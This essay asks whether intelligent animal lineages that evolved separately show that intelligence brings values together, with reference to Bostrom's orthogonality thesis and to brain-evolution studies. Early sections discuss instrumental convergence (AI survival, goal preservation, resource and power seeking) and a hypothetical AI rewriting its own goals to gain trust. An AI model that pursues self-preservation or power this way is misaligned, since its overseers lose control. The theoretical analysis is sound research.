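# What the convergent evolution of minds shows about whether intelligence brings values together

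## The claims about intelligence and values that animals might test

Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Wings are the standard example, and intelligence seems to be another. Apes, crows, parrots, whales and octopuses all solve problems that most animals cannot, and they became clever largely independently of one another. Their history therefore bears on whether minds come to want the same things as they become more capable, an old philosophical question that people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now have practical reasons to ask.

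Most writing on this question is about hypothetical minds. The main reference point is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012 and which says, roughly, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A looser group of opposing views holds that capable minds tend toward shared values, and perhaps toward good ones. Many people seem to hold such a view without arguing for it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that an AI system which performs better will also be safer and more moral. Intelligent animals provide evidence that both sides usually lack, because they have real minds with separate evolutionary histories. How much they can show depends on which claim is being tested, and there are at least four.

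### Intelligence, values and goals

"Intelligence" has a narrow meaning in this debate. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't require good judgement about what to aim for. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares normally about his future pains, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at arranging his life so that the agony falls on Tuesdays, which is the kind of skill Bostrom means by intelligence.

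The narrow meaning of intelligence, which leaves out a creature's aims, matters for animals too. If a creature had to have sensible or kind aims to count as intelligent, intelligent creatures would share values by definition, and studying crows could not test whether intelligence brings values together.

Intelligence also has more than one dimension. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) treats an increase in intelligence as a gain on at least one dimension with no loss on the others. By that standard, many pairs of species can't be ranked, because one may be better at making tools and the other better at working out what a rival can see.

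A broad definition of values works best. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines them as systematic preferences, the criteria by which a creature consistently ranks some options above others. Under this definition, moral values are one kind among many, and a taste for ripe fruit is another. Heylighen contrasts a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find a water hole, with a ball, which goes wherever something pushes it.

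What a mind wants for its own sake is a final goal, and what it wants as a means to something else is an instrumental goal. Watching an animal rarely shows which kind of goal it is pursuing. An ape that grooms a companion may simply like doing it, or may do it to gain the companion's support in the next fight. The difference matters here because minds with quite different final goals will often seek the same means, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Even a machine that wanted only to count grains of sand would have a reason to stay in working order. Bostrom lists survival, the preservation of one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources as things that would help with almost any aim.

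It is less clear how far this helps predict behaviour. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examined the best-known case, the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. He found some truth in it, but also found that one often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing something about what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which crows don't have.

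Food helps an animal pursue nearly any goal, and natural selection has made most animals, intelligent or not, want food and safety for their own sake. So if crows and apes both guard their food, that is not evidence that intelligence has brought their final values together.

### Convergence and shared ancestry

Sharks and dolphins both have a tapering body, a fin on the back and a powerful tail. Dolphins descend from mammals that walked on land and had long since lost any fishlike form their remote ancestors had. The lineage evolved a streamlined body again when it returned to the sea. The lineage of the extinct marine reptile *Ichthyosaurus* did the same, and *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* gives its resemblance to dolphins and many fish as a spectacular case of convergence. Motani and Shimada (2023), in *Skeletal convergence in thunniform sharks, ichthyosaurs, whales,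 and tunas*, trace the likeness into the skeleton. Eyes have converged even more often, with at least 49 animal lineages separately evolving organs that detect light.

By contrast, sharks and dolphins both have a backbone because their common ancestor had one. Biologists call this homology, or shared ancestry. The backbone evolved only once, so the number of species that have inherited it doesn't show whether it would evolve again. The same applies to motives. If humans and chimpanzees both console distressed companions, they may have inherited the habit from a common ancestor, in which case the two species provide only one piece of evidence.

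Convergent traits also tend not to be identical. According to *Flexibility of Heterocercal Tails*, a comparison of shark and ichthyosaur swimming, the two groups have similar tails, except that the spine runs into the longer upper lobe in sharks and into the longer lower lobe in ichthyosaurs. The tails do the same job but evolved different structures. The same is probably true of motives, so two species might both defend their companions but have rather different feelings behind the behaviour.

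Biologists disagree about why convergence happens. *Body-axis organization in tetrapods* distinguishes an externalist view, that natural selection repeatedly favors the same good solution to the same problem, from an internalist view, that animal development can produce only a limited range of forms. Either explanation could apply to values. A motive might recur because it helps animals survive and reproduce, or because there are only a few workable ways to wire a brain.

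Neither explanation involves intelligence, which is the main difficulty with using animals as a test. Sharks and dolphins have the same shape because both swim fast through water. If two clever animals share a motive, the cause may likewise be their way of life (their breeding system, group structure and ecology) rather than their cleverness. To find out, one has to check whether less clever species that live the same way also share the motive.

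### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that a mind at any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. His reason is that a mind can search for good plans to achieve any goal.

A planner predicts what each available action would lead to, scores the results against some criterion, and picks the action with the highest score. The predictions don't depend on the criterion, so the planner would be just as good at pursuing a different goal if the criterion were changed. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong describes a hypothetical "oracle", a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, connected to a much simpler agent that can have any goal. The agent asks the oracle what each option would lead to and chooses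 the one that best serves its goal. Together they form a highly intelligent system with that goal. Anyone who denies that such a system could exist more or less has to deny that the oracle could exist.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind can't have a very complicated goal, because it lacks the memory to hold one. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong grants that the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes extremely complex goals and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

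David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that some desire must also be present. If he was right, a mind could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new final goal from it. Hume's view supports Bostrom's thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, a strong enough existing desire could override them, or a very intelligent mind might never form them.

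Heylighen rejects this picture. He argues that real intelligence can't be separated from values, because a mind with no prior sense of what matters would have to evaluate an unmanageable number of possible outcomes before it did anything. This is called the frame problem. In living things values came first, because an organism has to keep itself going or die, and evolution gave it internal stand-ins for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the berry can poison it. The argument seems right that a clever mind needs *some* values to narrow its search, but it leaves open which ones. A wolf and an octopus both have to ignore most of what surrounds them, but the frame problem doesn't require them to ignore the same things.

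Bostrom thought it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien cared about food, temperature, injury, predators and its offspring. A member of an intelligent social species might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. But he argued that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things. Finding that ravens and chimpanzees both resent free-riders would therefore not contradict his view.

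### Four claims that people confuse

The weak reading of the orthogonality thesis is the *possibility claim* that a highly intelligent mind with almost any final goal could exist. Bostrom supports this reading in a footnote, where he writes that most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, though it might still be hard in practice to give a mind a particular goal. Armstrong shows that anyone who denies the claim must believe that, for some goals, no designer, however able, could build an efficient mind that pursues them, and no pattern of training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. These are very strong beliefs, so the possibility claim is easy to accept.

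The *independence claim*, the strong reading, is that we can infer little about the values of minds that actually arise from their intelligence. Let I be a mind's level of intelligence and G be its having a certain final goal. The possibility claim is that for nearly every pairing of I and G, some possible mind has both. The independence claim is that P(G given I) is roughly equal to P(G), so learning how intelligent a mind is barely changes one's estimate of how likely it is to have that goal.

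These come apart easily. Within wide limits, an adult of almost any height could have almost any weight. Height still predicts weight fairly well.

Wording is usually what leads people to confuse the claim about which minds are possible with the claim about which are likely. "Orthogonal" contributes to this, since many people with some statistics hear it as "uncorrelated". In his abstract, Armstrong credits Bostrom with the idea that goals and intelligence levels are "independent of each other", and then defends a thesis about which agents *can exist*. He later argues that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He may well mean that it rules out few goals, but a reader can just as naturally take him to mean that intelligent agents are about as likely to have one goal as another, which the oracle construction doesn't show.

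A more explicit argument is that only a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible goals would suit human beings, so an intelligent mind will almost certainly have goals that don't. This relies on the unstated premise that minds arise by something like a random draw from the space of possible goals. Neither evolution nor AI development works that way. The conclusion could still be true, but it needs evidence about how minds come to exist, which the possibility claim doesn't provide.

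On the other side, the *shared-values claim* says that as minds become more capable, their final values become more alike. The *shared-morality claim* adds that these shared values include concern for others. People also tend to confuse these two claims, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives an argument that helps distinguish them. In its example, an AI system can rewrite its own goals and would benefit from the cooperation of a person, Alice. It promises her a reward, but she can see that it will have no reason to give it once she has cooperated, so she can't trust the promise. If the system visibly changes its goals so that it is strongly averse to breaking its word, Alice can trust it, and the system does better by its *old* goals than it would have without the change.

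If thousands of such systems compete, all close to the edge of survival, each can gain a little by giving up a bit more of what it originally wanted in exchange for goals that influence its rivals favourably. Miller and colleagues think the survivors would end up with nearly the same goals. These shared goals need not be moral, since the same logic rewards credible threats as much as credible promises. (According to a related argument, selection favours minds whose goal is intelligence itself.) Miller and colleagues' claim is theoretical and has no data behind it, and animals can't rewrite their goals, though natural selection can do something similar over generations. Miller and colleagues also think intelligence and goals would still vary freely for a mind that had no serious rivals. The pressure toward shared goals therefore comes from the presence of rivals, which in an animal would count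 as part of its way of life.

The shared-morality claim has better-developed defences. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If he is right, minds that become very capable would usually develop moral abilities in the process. Dung notes that this would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it, but would go against its spirit. Bostrom's thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are.

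Dung's main reply is that moral understanding is distinct from moral motivation, so a mind could give excellent answers about what it ought to do and not care about doing it. A similar worry applies to animals. A creature that is good at reading what its companions need is also well placed to exploit them, so evidence of social understanding is not yet evidence of concern. Dung argues that the thesis would be seriously damaged by proof that certain final goals are necessary for having or learning certain abilities.

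The forum post *Alien Axiology* argues directly from animals to morality. It claims that since eyes have evolved many times, we should expect cooperative values to evolve in all intelligent life. It describes behaviour as becoming more social and cooperative as species spread and grow more intelligent, from ants and bees to dolphins and humans. But ants cooperate about as thoroughly as any animal and are not among the most intelligent, which suggests that cooperation has a source other than intelligence. The post also sets aside the extinctions that humans have caused, on the ground that people mostly didn't intend them.

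### How values might move as intelligence grows

The independence claim and the shared-values claim can't both be true, but they can both be false, because intelligence might change values in some regular way without making them all alike. Häggström illustrates this with an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong, in which a mind's final goal is a point in a space of possible goals. If the mind revises its goal over time, the point traces a path, and one can ask where such paths stop.

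According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind at nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any goal and keep it. Häggström argues that a mind considering a new goal has to judge it by some standard, and its only standard is the goal it already has. A mind that wants paperclips and wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will usually keep its current goal.

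At the other extreme, there is a single end point, the goal that an objectively true morality prescribes. Häggström argues that this requires three contested philosophical views to be true together: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that an agent that knows them must act on them. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it holds. Between the extremes, there could be a few end points, each reached by minds whose goals start near it. There might also be no end point, in which case goals keep changing indefinitely.

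Häggström had in mind a single machine that thinks about its goals, which is different from a lineage that evolves over millions of years. Most animals presumably never reflect, in the sense of reasoning about their own values with the possibility of revising them. The convergent morality thesis, on which many minds would agree after enough reflection, is therefore a separate matter. Häggström's picture is still a useful analogy, mainly because it allows for a few end points. Clever mammals and birds might have come to resemble one another while octopuses became very different. Someone who looked only for universal agreement, or only for no agreement, would misread that result.

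Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis is another middle position. It says that greater intelligence tends to change a mind's values without bringing all minds to the same ones, because beliefs and values don't separate cleanly. One of her arguments is that a mind has to express what it wants in terms of some picture of the world. When it learns that the picture was wrong, it must decide how to express the old goal in the new picture, and there may be no single right way to do this. Learning has then changed the value, or at least forced a choice about it.

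Another argument is that an animal's behaviour may not reveal its beliefs and values, because animals with different beliefs and values can make the same choices. Suppose a jay must either hide a nut or eat it now, and it thinks a hard winter has a probability of 0.2. The hidden nut would be worth 10 to it in a hard winter and 1 in a mild one, while eating the nut now is worth 2 either way. Hiding has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 and eating has 2, so the jay hides the nut. A second jay thinks hard and mild winters are equally likely, but everything that happens in a hard winter matters only a quarter as much to it, so in a hard winter the hidden nut is worth 2.5 and the eaten one 0.5. For this jay, hiding has an expected value of 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.75 and eating has 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25. Both totals are 0.625 times those of the first jay, so the second jay also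 hides the nut, and the two would agree on any other choice whose outcomes depended on whether the winter was hard or mild.

Two animals with different beliefs and different values can behave identically. Experimenters can partly get around this by changing what an animal knows and watching what it does, but any claim that two species want the same thing still rests on assumptions about what each believes.

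If the obliqueness thesis is right, clever lineages should differ from their less clever relatives in what they want, and those differences should be only partly shared across the clever lineages. Nearly any mixed result would fit this prediction, and Taylor herself says it is hard even to formulate a question about how oblique the relation between intelligence and values is. The thesis is more useful as a warning against simple answers than as a rival hypothesis to test.

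### What each claim predicts about clever animals

Helping here means voluntary behaviour that benefits another individual at little or no loss to the helper. It is the easiest sign of concern for others to observe in animals that can't describe their motives.

| Claim | What one should see among separately evolved clever species if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility claim | Nothing in particular, since every pattern fits | No finding about animals |
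| Independence claim | Given a species' ancestry and way of life, its cleverness adds little to a forecast of what it wants | A final value that goes with cleverness across lineages that live in different ways |
| Shared-values claim | Clever lineages resemble one another in their final values more than their less clever relatives do | Clever lineages that differ as widely as their less clever relatives |
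| Shared-morality claim | The values that clever lineages share include concern for others, which shows in helping even where their way of life gives no special reason for it | Clever species that are indifferent to others, or helping that follows way of life and not cleverness |

The comparison with less clever relatives is the most important part of this table. Without it, a list of traits that apes and parrots share would not show whether those traits are linked to intelligence, because pigeons might have them too.

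The top row follows because the possibility claim is about which minds can exist. A clever animal with peculiar values would prove that one peculiar combination of intelligence and values can occur, since whatever exists is possible. But if no animal has a certain combination, that doesn't show that no mind could. If every clever species on Earth turned out to be gentle and generous, we would learn something important about how natural selection shapes clever animals on this planet. That wouldn't make a clever mind that wants only paperclips any less possible, and any good arguments against that possibility would have to come from outside zoology.

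How much animals can count against the shared-values claim depends on how strict the claim is. If the claim is that *every* mind above a certain level of capability has the same final values, a single lineage above that level with different final values refutes it. Few people defend a claim that strict. If the claim is only that capable minds tend to share final values, such a lineage is one piece of evidence against it, to weigh against the lineages that fit the tendency.

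A defender can protect even the strict version from counterexamples by setting the required level of capability above anything that has yet evolved. Octopuses would then fall below that level, but so would crows and dolphins, so the defender could no longer cite the kindness of dolphins as evidence.

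## How to count independent origins of intelligence

Sharks and dolphins count as two cases of a streamlined body because their last common ancestor didn't have one. The same test applies to clever animals, one trait at a time, because two species can evolve one trait separately while inheriting another. The number of cases is the number of times the trait arose on the family tree, which is usually much smaller than the number of living species that have it.

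Biologists can't test the intelligence of extinct animals, so they infer it from living descendants. The unremarkable descendants matter as much as the clever ones. Crows and apes share an ancestor that lived about 300 million years ago and also gave rise to lizards, turtles and crocodiles. If that ancestor was as clever as a crow, each of those reptile lineages must have lost the ability, and so must many lineages of birds and mammals. If it wasn't, the ability only had to appear twice. Two gains make a simpler history than one gain and many losses. The simpler history can still be wrong, because lineages do lose traits, as snakes lost their legs.

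Deciding which lineages to count requires a definition of intelligence that, like Bostrom's, leaves out motives. *The Cosmic Zoo*, a paper on how likely complex life is to evolve, defines intelligence as the ability to integrate experience so as to anticipate the future. Its signs of intelligence are complex adaptive behaviour in the wild, tool use, and learning unnatural tasks in a laboratory. None of these depends on what the animal wants. By this standard, the usual candidates are apes, cetaceans (whales and dolphins), elephants, corvids (crows, ravens and jays), parrots, and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). A crow and an ape that pass the same test may not be using the same ability.

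### The six lineages and their common ancestors

| Split | Rough date | What the common ancestor probably had |
|---|---|---|
| Corvids and parrots | 60 million years ago | Warm blood and a bird forebrain already dense with neurons |
| Apes and cetaceans | 90 million years ago | Warm blood, a layered neocortex, and mothers that suckled their young |
| Elephants and the other two mammal groups | 100 million years ago | Much the same |
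| Birds and mammals | 320 million years ago | Four legs, eyes and a simple vertebrate forebrain, in a lizardlike body |
| Cephalopods and vertebrates | Over 550 million years ago | A very simple nervous system, in a tiny wormlike body |

Each of the three mammal groups has close relatives that are less clever. Cetaceans share an ancestor with cattle and hippos, and elephants' nearest living relatives include manatees and hyraxes. This suggests that each group became clever independently. Their brains also evolved differently. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, the African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Its cerebral cortex has twice the volume of a human's but a third as many neurons. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* concludes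 that the cetacean cortex evolved along very different lines from that of primates.

Some critics reply that apes and dolphins didn't really converge, since both have mammalian brains that grow under shared genetic controls. Marino (2008), in *Beautiful Minds*, a review of a book about apes and dolphins, accepts that they share these controls but argues that convergence occurs at different levels. All life on Earth has a common ancestor, so by a strict enough standard nothing has ever converged, but primates and cetaceans enlarged their brains by different routes. This seems right, but it means we can't say whether they converged without specifying the trait.

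Corvids and parrots are a harder case of the same problem. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compared 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many brain neurons as reptiles of the same body size. A goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird, has about twice as many as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile. Yet the study found only four major upward shifts in over 300 million years: one in the ancestors of mammals, one in the ancestors of birds, one in monkeys and apes, and one in the "core land birds", which include hawks, owls, parrots and songbirds (the group corvids belong to).

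Crows and parrots therefore inherited the same two shifts. They may have become clever separately, since most songbirds are not as clever as crows, but they started from a brain that was already unusual. The four shifts are not four origins of intelligence either. Hawks and owls share the land-bird shift but don't have the crow's reputation for cleverness, while elephants and cetaceans had no shift of their own in this analysis. Kverková and colleagues expect that wider sampling could reveal more shifts. Some experts Fessl consulted for *Reptiles are the Real Bird Brains* also doubt that the number of neurons is the right measure of cognitive capacity.

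### The 2025 studies of bird and mammal brains

Anatomists once thought that birds were not very intelligent because they lack a neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain where anatomists located reasoning. Birds have clumps of neurons instead. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the wiring of one such region, the dorsal ventricular ridge, and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, the upper forebrain that all vertebrates have. He concluded that the two structures had evolved separately. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), one camp continued to compare adult circuits while the other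 continued to compare embryos.

In February 2025 *Science* published three studies that bear on the dispute. In one, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues followed a sensory circuit as it formed in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals some neurons receive signals from the senses, others combine them, and others send the result to the rest of the brain. To date the birth of each neuron, the researchers gave embryos a chemical label that dividing cells take up. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge but after other neurons in the mouse's neocortex. The ridge also grows from a part of the embryo that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas concerned with smell.

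They then compared which genes were active in each cell. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had matured into different types in chicks and mice. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen signals, were much alike in both species, and other researchers have found equivalent ones in animals as distant as lampreys. For comparison, the team's earlier work found that neurons in the cerebellum form in the same order across reptiles, birds and mammals, as one would expect of an inherited circuit.

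*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) presents an atlas of the cell types in the chicken's pallium. It reports a similar result, except that excitatory neurons around the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had changed little. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) uses deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type, and reports more resemblance. The excitatory neurons of birds and mammals were similar to varying degrees, and those in one part of the bird pallium were most like the neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

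This is good evidence that the circuits evolved separately, but it isn't proof. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues say their methods can't definitively rule out inheritance, because a circuit could keep its function while the way embryos build it changes. They also assume that an inherited circuit must develop in an equivalent way, which not everyone in the field accepts. Their gecko results are harder to interpret, since one gecko circuit forms in the same order as in the mouse and another in the same order as in the chick. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, an earlier paper by Suzuki and Hirata, argued that the common ancestor already had the types of neuron that make up the different layers of the neocortex. The 2025 results have not ended the argument. Maria Tosches, who studies vertebrate brain development, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles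 was right, while Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas.

Chickens, mice and geckos all have the three-part circuit, and none of them is especially clever, so the circuit alone doesn't make an animal a good planner. Crows and apes added to it later under either account of its origin, so the case for counting clever birds and clever mammals separately doesn't depend on which account is right.

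### Inherited parts, and why they matter more for motives

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers behind the chick and mouse comparison, likened the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is also apt because, although flight evolved separately in the two groups, both kinds of wing are modified forelimbs, and both groups inherited forelimbs from a four-legged ancestor. The camera-like eyes of octopuses and humans also evolved separately, yet both detect light with opsins, proteins already present in their common ancestor.

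Much of what makes an animal want things is also inherited. In vertebrates, bursts of dopamine mark outcomes that are better than expected, and the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, uses them to make the successful action more likely next time. *Adult Striatal Neurogenesis*, a comparison of pigeons, mice, macaques and humans, describes remarkable similarities in how the striatum develops in birds and mammals, and similar chemistry and connections. Loonen, in *Birds may represent a useful animal model for studying human mental disorders*, describes the lower striatum and the structures around the amygdala, which is important for fear and other emotions, as reasonably similar in the two groups. The pallium, however, differs greatly between them.

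The chemistry of bonding is also old. Oxytocin, which helps mammal mothers bond with their young, belongs to a family of hormones older than the split between vertebrates and cephalopods. Birds have a close relative of it called mesotocin, and octopuses have their own versions.

Bird and mammal brains differ most in the parts most involved in reasoning and least in those most involved in motivation. A raven and a chimpanzee that solve the same puzzle are probably using brain circuitry that their lineages elaborated separately. Shared ancestry is a much more serious alternative to separate evolution as an explanation for why both seek out companions. The same two species can therefore count as two independent cases of an ability but only one case of a motive.

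This argument has limits, because an inherited chemical doesn't determine what an animal wants. An octopus mother usually guards her eggs until they hatch and then dies, so despite the hormones her young never know a parent. Some of the old structures have also changed. *The proto-cortical amygdala* reports that parts of the amygdala differ so much between classes of animal that exact counterparts are hard to identify. Dopamine is ancient, but clever birds and mammals apparently evolved separately a dense supply of it to the forebrain areas that combine information, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*.

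A motive can evolve separately in two lineages even if both inherited its ingredients from a common ancestor. Most living reptiles leave their young to fend for themselves, so the lizardlike ancestor of birds and mammals probably did too, and feeding the young would then have evolved separately in each group. But if hormones inherited from that ancestor made the habit easy to evolve, its recurrence is weaker evidence about minds that never had those hormones.

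### Basins of convergence

*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) states such conditions by describing a case of convergence in three parts: an attractor state, the form that lineages approach; a selection pressure that pushes them toward it; and a basin, the set of starting points from which the pressure has that effect. For sharks and dolphins, the attractor is the streamlined body, and the pressure comes from the physics of water and the need for speed and efficiency. The basin is a certain way of hunting fish, and an animal seems to need a backbone to enter it. Squid, which have no backbone, swim fast in the same water but look quite different.

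Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that every convergence depends on some earlier condition. Within the basin of lineages that meet this condition, evolution is unusually predictable, but outside it the same pressure may produce a different result or none. Researchers can't observe the edge of a basin directly, so they have to infer it from the lineages that converged and from those that might have converged but didn't. Kulveit and Hadshar also warn against mistaking a widely inherited trait for a convergent one, and give hooves as an example.

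Intelligence itself depends on earlier conditions. *The Cosmic Zoo* identifies a nervous system as the prerequisite, after which intelligence evolved independently in several major groups. For land vertebrates, Kverková and colleagues suggest warm blood as another. Neurons use a lot of energy even at rest, and an animal that saves energy by letting its body cool can't sustain many of them. A warm-blooded animal already uses so much energy that extra neurons add proportionally little. The naked mole-rat is a suggestive exception among mammals. It controls its temperature poorly and has about as few neurons for the size of its forebrain as a reptile. Intelligence doesn't require warm blood in every group, since octopuses are cold-blooded and have around half a billion neurons, most of them outside the brain.

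Social life is the condition that matters most for values. Kulveit and Hadshar mention the hypothesis that animals became clever by competing to understand one another, and observe that all the clever lineages on their list are social. If animals had to be social to become clever, any clever animal would have a social animal's motives, and it would be very hard to separate the effects of social life from those of intelligence.

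Cephalopods are the best evidence that a large brain can evolve without a demanding social life. LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026) describes an analysis of 79 cephalopod species, most of them largely solitary, that found no link between sociality and brain size. Species living in shallow water or on the seafloor tended to have larger brains than those in the deep or open ocean, perhaps because complex surroundings reward learning. Brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, and a correlation across living species can't establish why their ancestors' brains changed. Still, the finding suggests that there are at least two routes to a large brain, and that only one of them is social.

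### A worked count

Suppose someone claims 14 cases of evolved intelligence: chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans; bottlenose dolphins and killer whales; African and Asian elephants; ravens, New Caledonian crows and scrub jays; grey parrots and keas; and common octopuses and cuttlefish. Grouping them by lineage leaves six. The total may fall further, depending on which inherited features might explain the trait under study. Each row of the table below also includes the mergers from the rows above it.

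| Inherited feature that might explain the trait | Lineages that become one case | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 |
| The neuron-dense forebrain of core land birds | Corvids and parrots | 5 |
| The neocortex and maternal care of early placental mammals | Apes, cetaceans and elephants | 3 |
| The reward circuits of early land vertebrates | Birds and mammals | 2 |
| Neurons and the oxytocin family of hormones | All six | 1 |

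Five or six independent origins is a fair count for toolmaking, because there is no sign that any of the common ancestors made tools. A mother's attachment to her young counts as one case across apes, dolphins and elephants, since the ancestor of all three already suckled its offspring. For a motive that rests directly on the vertebrate reward system, such as working for a treat, birds and mammals together are one case and cephalopods are the other. This makes cephalopods especially important, and *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* says that comparing them with clever vertebrates allows inferences "with less bias from shared ancestry".

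Some of these mergers are debatable. Octopuses and cuttlefish separated well over 200 million years ago, and they should count as two origins if their common ancestor was not intelligent. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, a paper on why human-level intelligence is rare, treats capuchin monkeys as having evolved apelike abilities independently. That would add an independent origin of tool use, but not of high neuron numbers, which capuchins and apes both inherited from a common ancestor.

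Counting related lineages as one origin also discounts only their similarities. Apes and dolphins may want the same thing because they inherited the desire from a common ancestor. But ancestry can't explain why they would want very different things after starting from the same kind of brain, so any such difference counts in full against the claim that intelligence brings values together.

Lineages with separate ancestry can still influence each other's evolution. Birds and mammals have shared the land for their whole history, and each has hunted, robbed and competed with the other. If clever mammals made life harder for less intelligent birds, intelligence did not evolve entirely independently in the two groups. That is some reason not to count them as two separate origins, but it doesn't explain why most birds and mammals that faced the same rivals did not become more intelligent. The objection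 applies less to octopuses, though fish and marine mammals do hunt them.

### Two ways to get the count wrong

One common mistake is to count species instead of origins. People make it when they treat tests of another dolphin species as evidence of another origin, or when they plot dozens of species as separate points on a graph without accounting for shared ancestry. A milder form is to list a group alongside one that contains it. Kulveit and Hadshar name "primates, apes, corvids, cetaceans, elephants" as groups in which higher intelligence evolved, but apes are primates, so the five entries may represent only four origins.

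Another mistake is to choose lineages because they resemble us. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* credits elephants, cetaceans and some birds with traits very similar to those of apes, including grief, altruism, envy, compassion and a grasp of number. Those observations may be accurate, but if species are counted partly because they show compassion, the count can't be evidence that intelligent species tend to be compassionate.

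The same bias also leaves lineages out. Several lineages of sharks, rays and bony fishes have evolved relatively large brains, but few lists of clever animals mention them. Kulveit and Hadshar's list allows for further cases but omits cephalopods, so the pattern they notice, that all the clever lineages are social, may partly reflect which lineages they chose. A fairer procedure would set a standard of ability in advance, include every lineage that meets it, and only then look at what its members want.

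Our own lineage is a special case of this bias. Only an intelligent species asks how often intelligence evolves, so it will always find at least one example, itself, however unlikely its own evolution was. Estimates of how easily intelligence arises should therefore rely on cases outside human ancestry.

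## Which thinking abilities have evolved more than once

Lineages that evolved intelligence separately may be clever in different ways. To find out, researchers have run experiments on memory for particular events, planning, self-control, and keeping track of what others see or know. Many of the bird experiments use hidden food, because corvids often cache food, which means hiding it to eat later, and also raid one another's caches. Researchers can therefore use caching to test whether a jay remembers what it hid, plans for later and keeps its food from other birds.

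### Remembering what happened where and when

Psychologists distinguish knowing a fact from remembering an event, and call memory for events episodic. In humans, episodic memory comes with a feeling of reliving the past, and nobody knows how to check for that feeling in an animal that can't talk. Researchers therefore test for "episodic-like" memory, which is the ability to remember what happened, where, and how long ago, and to act on all three together.

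*Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) reviews many experiments, including the standard one, which Clayton and Dickinson published in 1998. California scrub-jays hid wax worms, which they like but which rot, and peanuts, which keep. They could search for the food either 4 or 124 hours later. The researchers removed all the food before each search so the birds couldn't smell it. One group had learned that worms rot, while the other had only found fresh worms. After 4 hours, both groups looked for worms. After 124 hours, the birds that knew about rotting looked for peanuts, and the others still looked for worms. About six of the eight birds in each group searched first where the researchers had predicted.

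In a later version, jays hid crickets and peanuts, and only afterwards learned from a different tray whether crickets stay fresh for three days. Birds that learned the crickets would have spoiled went to the peanuts, and the rest went to the crickets. They had applied what they learned to their memory of the food they had already hidden, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit of returning to a rewarding place.

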